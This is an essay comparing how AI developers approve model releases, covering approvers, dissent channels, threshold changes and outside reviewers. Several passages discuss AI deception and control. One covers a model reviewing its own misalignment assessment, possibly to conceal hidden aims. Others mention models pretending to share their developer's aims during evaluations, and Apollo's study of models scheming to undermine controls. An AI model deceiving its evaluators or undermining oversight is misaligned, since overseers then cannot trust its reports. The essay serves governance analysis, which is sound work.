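Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over as RSO in October 2024. The policy describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff". It doesn't specify who makes the appointment, how long it lasts or who can end it, so the office has no formal protection from a chief executive who finds it inconvenient. Kaplan has some informal protection as a co-founder, because dismissing him would attract attention and require an explanation. A less prominent successor would not have that protection.

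His other post, as chief science officer, is a more serious difficulty because it gives him a professional interest in the success of the research whose products he must judge as RSO. The policy doesn't bar the RSO from holding such a post or require a separate reporting line to the board. He presumably also has a large stake in the company, whose value depends in part on the releases he approves. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports would disqualify him on several grounds.

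The RSO does have excellent access to information. He sees the full report and the internal criticism, oversees how the policy is implemented and resourced, and reviews major contracts for consistency with it. As a scientist who understands how the models work, he is also harder to mislead than an outside director would be. Anthropic has in effect chosen expertise and authority over distance from the work. That choice is defensible for one of two approvers, but it is harder to defend because the other is the chief executive.

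The policy's recommendations for the industry are stricter about trusting executives. Anthropic recommends that companies whose models can automate AI research have controls strong enough to stop insiders, explicitly including the chief executive, from getting round the rules on model use. thezvi welcomes that recommendation in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed commentary on the February rewrite. The recommendation covers the misuse of models, and the chief executive and one colleague still decide whether to approve a release.

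### Routes for dissent

Employees have several ways to object, and the simplest starts with reading the report. Anthropic shares the final, unredacted version with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted version. Anthropic restricted access because it has grown quickly and because some information relevant to the risk is very sensitive. The unredacted version still has many readers, any of whom can notice if the public version omits something important.

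Staff can also report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose between at least two recipients, the RSO and an executive who doesn't report to him. If the complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update that includes unsubstantiated complaints, and hears promptly of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect complainants from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. A March revision (Anthropic, 2026) also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

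All of this works best when somebody has broken a rule. If an engineer thinks Heron's risk is 6 per cent, but the two executives have honestly concluded that it is half a per cent, she has no breach to report. She can put her view in the internal feedback, which the directors and trustees will receive with the decision. The policy gives her no further step and does not require the directors to respond. Most serious disagreements about a release will probably be like this, because they concern how to interpret uncertain evidence.

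### What changed since 2024

The October 2024 version set a firmer barrier. Anthropic undertook not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and it defined the capability thresholds that would require stronger ones. Its staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough below each threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic had to have the stronger safeguards in place before going ahead. The approvers had plenty of room to judge the evidence, but the company had decided beforehand what would follow from their conclusion about a model's capabilities.

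The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the demanding standards moved to the industry list, which the company says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It still promises to delay development or deployment in certain circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over every competitor and no strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. In other circumstances, pausing is optional. The approvers used to ask mainly whether a safeguard met a standard. They now also ask whether the benefits justify the risks, a question that careful people can answer quite differently.

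In exchange, Risk Reports now set out the company's reasoning for others to criticise, and since April the LTBT has been able to request an external review. It had not requested one by August, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Thezvi also reads the new policy as a set of points at which someone could say no, with few firm commitments about when they should, which seems fair. The value of such a system depends heavily on the people who hold the vetoes, whereas a fixed rule puts some pressure even on people who would like to ignore it.

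Outsiders can also tell more easily when a company breaks a firm rule, such as a deadline, than when it wrongly decides that a model's benefits exceed its risks. In its 2024 review of the first year under its rules, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the effect on safety minimal and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

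The two executives who apply the policy also propose changes to it, which the board approves after consulting the LTBT. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The 26 May version revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) that the threshold had covered models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that can functionally replace scarce human experts. Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the threshold. Mythos 5 might well have crossed it under the older wording.

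Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about, which may be true. Crossing the threshold would also have had limited practical effect, mainly extending existing protections to more kinds of use and requiring Anthropic to warn policymakers about specific dangers. Even so, a company that changes a threshold shortly before a model reaches it should expect people to ask whether it did so because of the threat or because of the model.

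### The gap that the February report missed

The best evidence of how well the procedure finds mistakes comes from a failure that Anthropic disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. A setting meant only for Anthropic's employees had switched off both the blocking and the record of alerts. About 50,000 contractors had access to these platforms, which handled some 133 million exchanges in that time. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* adds that many of the firms that recruited the contractors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated criminal.

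The Risk Report of February 2026 appeared while the classifiers were still off, and it did not include the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It rated the danger from chemical and biological weapons as very low. Internal critics can point out a weak argument, but the report contained no argument about those platforms, and no alerts suggested that one was missing. To notice the gap, the two approvers would have needed someone to ask which groups of users the report had left out.

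When Anthropic discovered the fault, it used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the old exchanges. The search flagged 1,197 of them, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly malicious use, though a few could have served either good or bad ends. The company raised its risk estimate to "low but not negligible" and concluded that other undiscovered problems of the same sort were now more likely. That inference is right, and it also applies to the approval procedure, which had let a mistaken assumption through at every stage.

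thezvi, who had been sceptical of periodic Risk Reports, came round to them because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The August report runs to 186 pages. Directors who receive a document of that length after the decision will rely heavily on its summary and on the critics' comments, which makes the choice of critics more important than the policy's brief treatment of them would suggest.

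### Claude as a reviewer

Before publishing its August report, Anthropic also had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review the section on misalignment. The instance had access to a large share of the company's internal Slack channels, confidential documents and source code, and the review took 24 minutes. Few human reviewers could search that much internal discussion for contradictions in a reasonable time.

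Clubic reports that the review, which assessed the section's honesty, found it a largely faithful account of what Anthropic believes internally, with no claim that its writers seemed to know was false. But the review criticised one passage as more reassuring than the full record justified. The passage cited a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but didn't mention that the mechanism had repeatedly failed for a body of alignment research. iXBT reports a further objection, that the section omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

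A report can be honest and still wrong, so this test is narrower than the one the executives must apply. The February report may have faithfully described what Anthropic believed about its biological safeguards. Mythos 5 also had no power to delay the report or a release. The authors and the two executives decided what to do with its comments, as they would with any employee's.

Mythos 5 has an obvious conflict of interest because it is one of the main models whose possible misalignment the section assesses. The review disclosed this, according to The Next Web. Mythos 5 might write a reassuring review either sincerely or to conceal hidden aims, so its favourable verdict is little evidence of whether the model is safe. Its criticisms are more useful because people can check them against the internal record, whatever its motives were. For models that can automate research, Anthropic's policy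 similarly calls for very high standards of evidence and a careful look at whether an AI system could have manipulated the data. A model reviewer is useful as a source of leads, provided that a person follows them up and nobody counts its approval as a vote.

### Asking the researchers

One of the hardest judgements in a Risk Report is whether a model can automate AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress accelerates to roughly twice its usual rate and automation plausibly explains much of the acceleration. No standard test directly measures either condition. In February 2026, Anthropic was still using an earlier, lower threshold based on entry-level research work. It decided that Claude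 Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Staff opinion became a large part of the evidence. The finding on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, the outside reviewer, objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and the lack of evidence that the respondents were well calibrated. METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated one.

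The small sample is the easiest of these problems to quantify. Suppose a company picks 16 researchers at random and all of them say the model could not do a colleague's job. At 95 per cent confidence, up to 17 per cent of all researchers could still disagree, because if 17 per cent did, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. This calculation does not hold if the researchers volunteered or work closely with those responsible for the launch.

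A larger survey would not fix the other problems. If Larkfield asks only whether Heron could replace a junior researcher, one person may answer no because Heron fails at half the tasks, and another because it lacks a tool that engineers could build in a fortnight. The results would show the same answer, but the two reasons imply very different things about the next three months. Some people may also take "replace" to mean a machine that attends meetings, when the danger might come from one that only does most of the experiments. And Larkfield can't know how far to trust its researchers' confidence unless it has compared their earlier predictions with what later models could do.

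Questioning respondents about their answers afterwards can bias the result. Larkfield might find that four of its 16 researchers answered yes and ask only those four to explain. Some would have misread the question, and the count would fall. Some who answered no may have misread it too, but if nobody talks to them, the correction can only lower the count. The respondents also know that a yes could delay a launch they have worked hard on, and they may hold shares in the company. A fair procedure would question both groups in the same way and publish the answers from before and after.

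Researchers also can't observe the pace of the whole field from their own desks. They can report that a model saves them half a day, or that it gets lost in projects that last more than a week, and these reports are valuable because benchmarks seldom capture such things. But Anthropic's policy distinguishes between doubling researchers' productivity and doubling the rate of progress. If computing power and algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would make it 81-fold. A researcher who works twice as fast might contribute only a small part of that, since experiments still have to wait for computers.

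In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would be far slower without AI tools. Staff surveys could therefore show that the tools help a great deal without the threshold being crossed. By September the system card for Fable 5.1 compared the model's effect on internal research with the existing trend and cited external testing by METR that gave consistent results. Anthropic judged the model well below its human researchers and engineers. A trend and an outside test are better suited to the question than a poll of 16 colleagues, which is most useful as an early warning if the answers change suddenly from one model to the next.

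## How do Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI approve releases?

At Google DeepMind, an internal forum decides whether to release a model. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance decide, and Meta and Amazon have assigned the decision to senior leadership. xAI does not disclose who decides. METR has compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers, including these five, but most of what the five publish concerns dangerous abilities and safeguards, with only a few lines on who approves a model.

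### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Applications built on the models go through separate reviews. If Heron belonged to Google, the forum would decide whether to release it, and other reviewers would decide whether a security product could use it. In that report, Google doesn't say who sits on the forum, who appoints its members, how they settle disagreements or who can reverse their approval.

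Several councils also deal with safety. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the Responsibility and Safety Council judges research and projects against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. In March 2026 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sit on an AGI Futures Council, which makes recommendations on long-term questions.

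The Responsibility and Safety Council used to have a larger stated role. According to Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the council made release decisions after reviewing test results. The February 2025 safety framework named it and the AGI Safety Council as bodies that might review the company's plans for a dangerous model. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names neither and requires approval from "the appropriate governance function". This wording lets Google reorganise without rewriting its framework, but it also prevents outsiders from showing that the wrong body approved a release.

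The framework sorts models by Critical Capability Levels, each of which marks an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Lower, "tracked" levels cover significant but less severe harm. A model that reaches no level automatically counts as an acceptable risk. If it reaches a critical level, Google must write a safety case, and may release the model generally only after the governance function accepts the residual risk. Heron would therefore need a safety case only if the people who interpret the tests think that exploiting forty out of fifty flaws amounts to a critical ability.

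Google made a judgement of this kind about Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of cybersecurity tests but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results put it over the alert threshold, an early sign that a model may be approaching a critical level. Google concluded that it had not reached that level and wrote that "we deemed" the model acceptable for deployment, without naming a council or an executive. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not, but Google had meanwhile revised its method to reflect real-world harm more closely. The revision may well be an improvement, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to interpret, as did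 Anthropic's change of threshold in May 2026.

Google has to repeat the full assessment only if a new version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. This rule matters because the company releases models often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini cards dated between February and November 2026, about one every two and a half weeks. At that rate, most of the safety decisions are probably judgements that nothing important has changed.

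Google could also give Heron to a few trusted testers without the full assessment if the governance function accepted the risk. Its own staff could use Heron without that approval, because Google DeepMind requires approval for misuse risks only before external deployment. It does require approval for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, once a model reaches the relevant level.

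Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google may consider the risk that competitors' models already pose. OpenAI's framework requires a public announcement when the company does this, and Anthropic's requires the board's approval in some cases. Google's framework requires neither, so the people who normally assess and approve a model can decide by themselves that a release adds little risk.

In 2026 Google also moved many of the people who assess these risks. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over DeepMind from Demis Hassabis. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move from DeepMind to the global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and policy work. The team's work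 includes assessing whether Gemini could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team will lose access, independence and the ability to detect threats. King has given assurances about the team's access and headcount.

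On paper, the move makes the assessors more independent, since they no longer answer to the head of the laboratory that trains the models. But they now belong to an organisation that represents Google to governments, which has its own reasons to prefer reassuring findings. They may also hear less about a model while researchers are still building it. Whether they are more independent in practice depends on who can change their conclusions before the Launch Review forum reads them, which Google hasn't explained.

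### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which is separate from OpenAI's document of the same title, gives the final decision on deployment to the "Executive Officers" responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive a recommendation and the results of tests run before and after engineers add safeguards. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also describes a central process for verifying before release that staff have addressed the risks.

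The recommendation must argue that the safeguards reduce the risk to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. The officers must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. This is sensible, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe. But the framework doesn't assign anyone to write the case against release, so the officers may have to find the recommendation's weaknesses themselves.

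Microsoft rates each tracked ability of a model low, medium, high or critical. Its executives have less discretion than those at OpenAI or Anthropic in one respect, because they may not release a model that is still rated high or critical after safeguards. If Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment. In cybersecurity, a model is rated high if it gives an attacker of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly destructive attacks. If Heron met that description, and the two testers who got round its filter in three days were typical of such attackers, the executives could not approve a general release without breaking the framework, however large they thought the benefits were.

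Much depends on the rating, however, which is based on a "holistic" assessment that can consider what attackers can already do with other available tools. Microsoft also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation but has not yet set levels for either, so the executives have no threshold to apply to these dangers.

Under the framework, internal experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, so the engineers who built a model can't block outside evaluation. Internal audit and the board oversee the process, but the framework gives neither a stated power to reverse a release. It also doesn't name the Executive Officers or specify what happens if they disagree.

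Microsoft's framework also does not mention the safety board that the company shared with OpenAI. The omission could matter because Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own customers. The framework covers another company's model when Microsoft substantially modifies it, which means using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft resells unchanged seems to depend mostly on OpenAI's review and Microsoft's general rules.

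### The joint safety board and the tests in India

In October 2023, while preparing a summit on AI safety, the British government asked companies about their practices. Microsoft's answer, recorded in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, described a joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board that reviewed frontier models before release. Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* quotes the rule, under which capability thresholds agreed by the two companies would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". "Downstream" covers cases where one company builds the other's model into its own product. The board's members and voting rule are not disclosed.

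Microsoft had by then already tested a model without the board's approval, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose account *The New York Times* published in June 2024. He said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering it more widely.

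Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the newspaper that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He added that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Microsoft later corrected its account, acknowledging that Bing had run a small test which mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It also acknowledged that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. OpenAI gave a general statement for the original article, saying it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems.

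Microsoft thus confirmed the central claim that the test went ahead without review. It did not confirm that the board failed to act afterwards, which Kokotajlo had only heard second-hand. In March 2025 Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI's independent directors had learned of the missed approval by chance, when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. According to Hagey, neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned it during the meeting. She also reported that Altman once told the directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but that Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found it had approved only one.

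The board was never asked about the test in India, so a better chair or a different voting rule would have made no difference. Microsoft had the model on its own servers and could show its answers to users without any action by OpenAI. In those conditions, an approval rule works only if the people running the test remember it, think it applies to them and choose to obey it. An engineer might sincerely have thought that a small experiment in one country did not count as a release.

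Larkfield could build approval into the launch with a technical barrier, setting up its public servers so that they won't load Heron until two panel members have entered their keys. A contractual barrier would suit a partner that holds its own copy of the model. If the licence let Larkfield withdraw the model or claim damages after an unapproved launch, the partner's lawyers would have a reason to ask about the panel beforehand. Neither barrier is foolproof, because administrators can often get round a lock on their own machines, and Larkfield might hesitate to punish a partner that is also its largest investor, as Microsoft was for OpenAI. Still, either barrier would have meant that somebody had to break a rule knowingly rather than overlook it.

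An easier measure would be to log every model that reaches the public, with the name of the person who approved it. A year and a half after the test, Microsoft's spokesman gave a newspaper the wrong answer about which model the company had used. A log would have settled the question in minutes, and might also have alerted the board before users noticed anything odd. The board's later approval came too late to prevent whatever the test had done.

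### Meta, Amazon and xAI

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025 gave the release decision to "a leadership team". Research and product teams reviewed the assessment of residual risk, with reviewers from several disciplines joining "as needed". The leadership team could then approve the model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. The framework ruled out releasing a model whose risk remained high, and called for development to stop if the risk was critical. It did not identify the team's members or describe how they made decisions.

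Meta has since adopted an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of several companies' documents, finds that the material on Muse Spark, the model Meta launched in April 2026, describes the path to release much more explicitly than early safety reports such as the one for GPT-4. Even a very explicit procedure would have limits at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman and controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he could replace directors who wanted to reverse a release he supported.

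In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. His argument is fair if companies do stop when they find a problem. The delay would support it much more strongly if reviewers had imposed it on him than if he had chosen it himself, but his account does not establish which happened.

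Amazon was more precise in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of February 2025. If a model crosses a critical threshold, the evaluators must tell the senior vice president in charge of developing it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership reviews and approves the planned safeguards, then considers how well they performed in tests when deciding whether to release the model. The senior vice president has an interest in the launch, so it helps that the report also goes to two people outside the development team. Amazon does not specify which leaders make the decision or what happens if the security officer objects. The framework gives no outside body or board committee the power to reverse a launch.

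xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied more on numbers. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set a target for deployment of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. It also required a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. These limits are more definite than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", but the second is very lenient, since a model could be dishonest in 49 per cent of the cases and still pass.

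xAI also planned in 2025 to assign a "risk owner" to each main danger, without stating whether that person could stop a release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) cites a newer Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, under which the company tested the model's abilities in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Who reviews such results, and who decides on them, is not disclosed.

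### What independent gradings found

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed grading of these documents. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. One of its four categories, risk governance, includes whether a company has named risk owners, a set procedure for go/no-go decisions and an independent internal audit. Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent.

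That last figure is the most useful because it separates what companies have not yet worked out from what they could copy from a competitor now. But the scores measure what a company has written down, so a firm with a strong internal panel and a short document would score badly, and one that ignored an excellent document would score well. The Indian tests would not have changed Microsoft's score.

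The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, uses a broader method in its *AI Safety Index*. Independent experts review public evidence and companies' survey answers, then give letter grades in six areas, including governance and accountability. No company scored above a C+ overall in the December 2025 edition. The governance grade covers matters such as a company's legal structure and whistleblower policy, so a good grade doesn't imply that a release panel has any power.

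The 2026 assessment *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* deals with governance more directly, though it gives no score. It welcomes the tracked levels and the stricter security standard, but calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The governance section is three sentences long and states that Google has clearly defined who is responsible for what, but does not give the definitions.

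### Seven companies compared

In this table, "not disclosed" means that the documents described in these sections do not give that information. The company may still have a private rule or record. The entries for Meta, Amazon and xAI come from their 2025 frameworks, two of which the companies have since replaced.

| Company | Reviewing body | Who appoints it | Final decision-maker | Body that can reverse | Published voting rule | Published record of dissent |
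|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Chief executive or his designee | Board of directors | No vote described; the chair settles disagreements | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | No standing panel described; staff comment on draft Risk Reports | Not disclosed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not disclosed; the board and Trust must approve some Risk Reports in advance | Not disclosed | Some reviewers' criticisms published; the approvers' separate views not disclosed |
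| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum; councils also advise | Not disclosed | Launch Review forum | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | Central pre-release process | Not disclosed | Executive Officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Not disclosed; the board has general oversight | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Not disclosed | A leadership team | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
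| Amazon | Evaluation team, then senior leadership | Not disclosed | Senior leadership | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| xAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

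## What do outside reviewers and legal duties add?

Outside reviewers can give a company evidence it lacked and the public a second opinion. None of the organisations reviewing OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in late 2026 has a stated power to block a release. Most legal duties on developers concern what they must write down and publish. European Union rules also call for specific people to hold specific responsibilities, and EU regulators can demand the withdrawal of a model.

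### What a reviewer can change

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add evidence for them and guard against blind spots. Suppose Larkfield hires an outside firm whose testers get past Heron's filter in an afternoon, when the earlier testers needed three days. If the firm reports before the launch, the five reviewers may raise their estimates of the risk and the chief executive may change her mind. If it reports a month later and publishes its findings, customers and legislators learn that the filter is weak, but Heron is already on sale. The firm would control the decision only if Larkfield had promised not to launch without the firm's consent. None of the seven developers is known to have made such a promise.

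### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version is so heavily redacted that an outside safety researcher could not tell whether to agree with it. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each declare that a report is this heavily redacted. The condition about the model is weaker because it depends on Anthropic's own conclusion. Anthropic could wrongly decide that a model falls short of the threshold and so avoid the review that might have caught the mistake. The LTBT can address this by requesting a review of any report, though Anthropic may keep that review private.

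The bars on financial interests and close personal ties apply to the people who do the work and to everyone above them in their organisation. Close ties include family and romantic relationships and shared homes. Reviewers must also know how evaluations can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. These requirements are hard to meet together, since the people who know most about testing advanced models tend to have worked with the few companies that build them. The LTBT approves each reviewer, which helps because it does not have to take management's word that a tie is harmless.

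Reviewers must receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic may redact only what the law requires or what it needs to withhold to protect its legal rights. Anthropic then asks for public comments within thirty days. If Larkfield's executives approved a report and sent it to the board on 1 March, the reviewers could receive it on 8 March and publish on 7 April, more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report. That would help the directors, but the executives would still decide first. Anthropic also usually asks trusted outsiders for informal comments on the draft, and any that arrive in time go to the two executives.

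A formal reviewer assesses whether the report has enough information, sound reasoning and fair redactions. The reviewer may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. Jurkovic and colleagues did not have this protection in October, when Anthropic held a veto over their review. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That check could reveal a missed deadline but would not show whether a risk estimate was reasonable.

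### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has criticised Anthropic's arguments more than its conclusion that the risk is low. In May 2026 METR judged that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Besides the weak staff survey, METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all the work. A company that watches only for full automation could miss most of the acceleration.

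METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On the same day, METR published a longer study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work, based on staff interviews and internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the study found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025. That is twice the earlier pace, though METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

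According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seems already to have been crossed. If Anthropic came to agree, its next heavily redacted Risk Report would automatically need a full external review, so the disagreement is partly about how much outside scrutiny the company must accept. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has promised that the company will analyze where it stands against the policy.

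METR's reviews have also affected what Anthropic tells the public. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the company to update the public version to match the later one. METR says Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public report, a draft of the internal critics' review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review appeared on 12 March, weeks after the model went on sale. No published account credits a METR review with stopping or delaying a release.

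METR (2026) argues in its June progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for addressing misalignment than assessments of one model at its public launch. This makes sense for a danger that can arise while a model is still in internal use. But periodic assessments are further removed from the decision a panel has to make about a particular model.

### METR inside Anthropic

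In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. By 15 October, Reuters reported, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

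UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. These conversations could be as valuable as the documents. For example, the February Risk Report did not mention the contractors' platforms where the biological filters were off, but a reviewer who worked near the engineers might have asked about them.

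Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. The highest tier adds employee-like access on similar publication terms, and METR is the only organisation in it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

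Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. This is a large improvement on the earlier review, in which Anthropic had a veto. Readers can now learn that the two sides disagree, even if they cannot judge who is right.

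### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman matched Amodei's pledge in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all narrower than METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that their access is limited to models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which may also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons.

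METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities there. According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed, and the two have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI find faults during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi reasonably compares its role to contract work.

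Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training are good enough to detect deception and similar behaviour. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December. A longer assessment planned for early 2027 would also cover how test results inform release decisions. That assessment is the only part of the programme that deals directly with sign-off.

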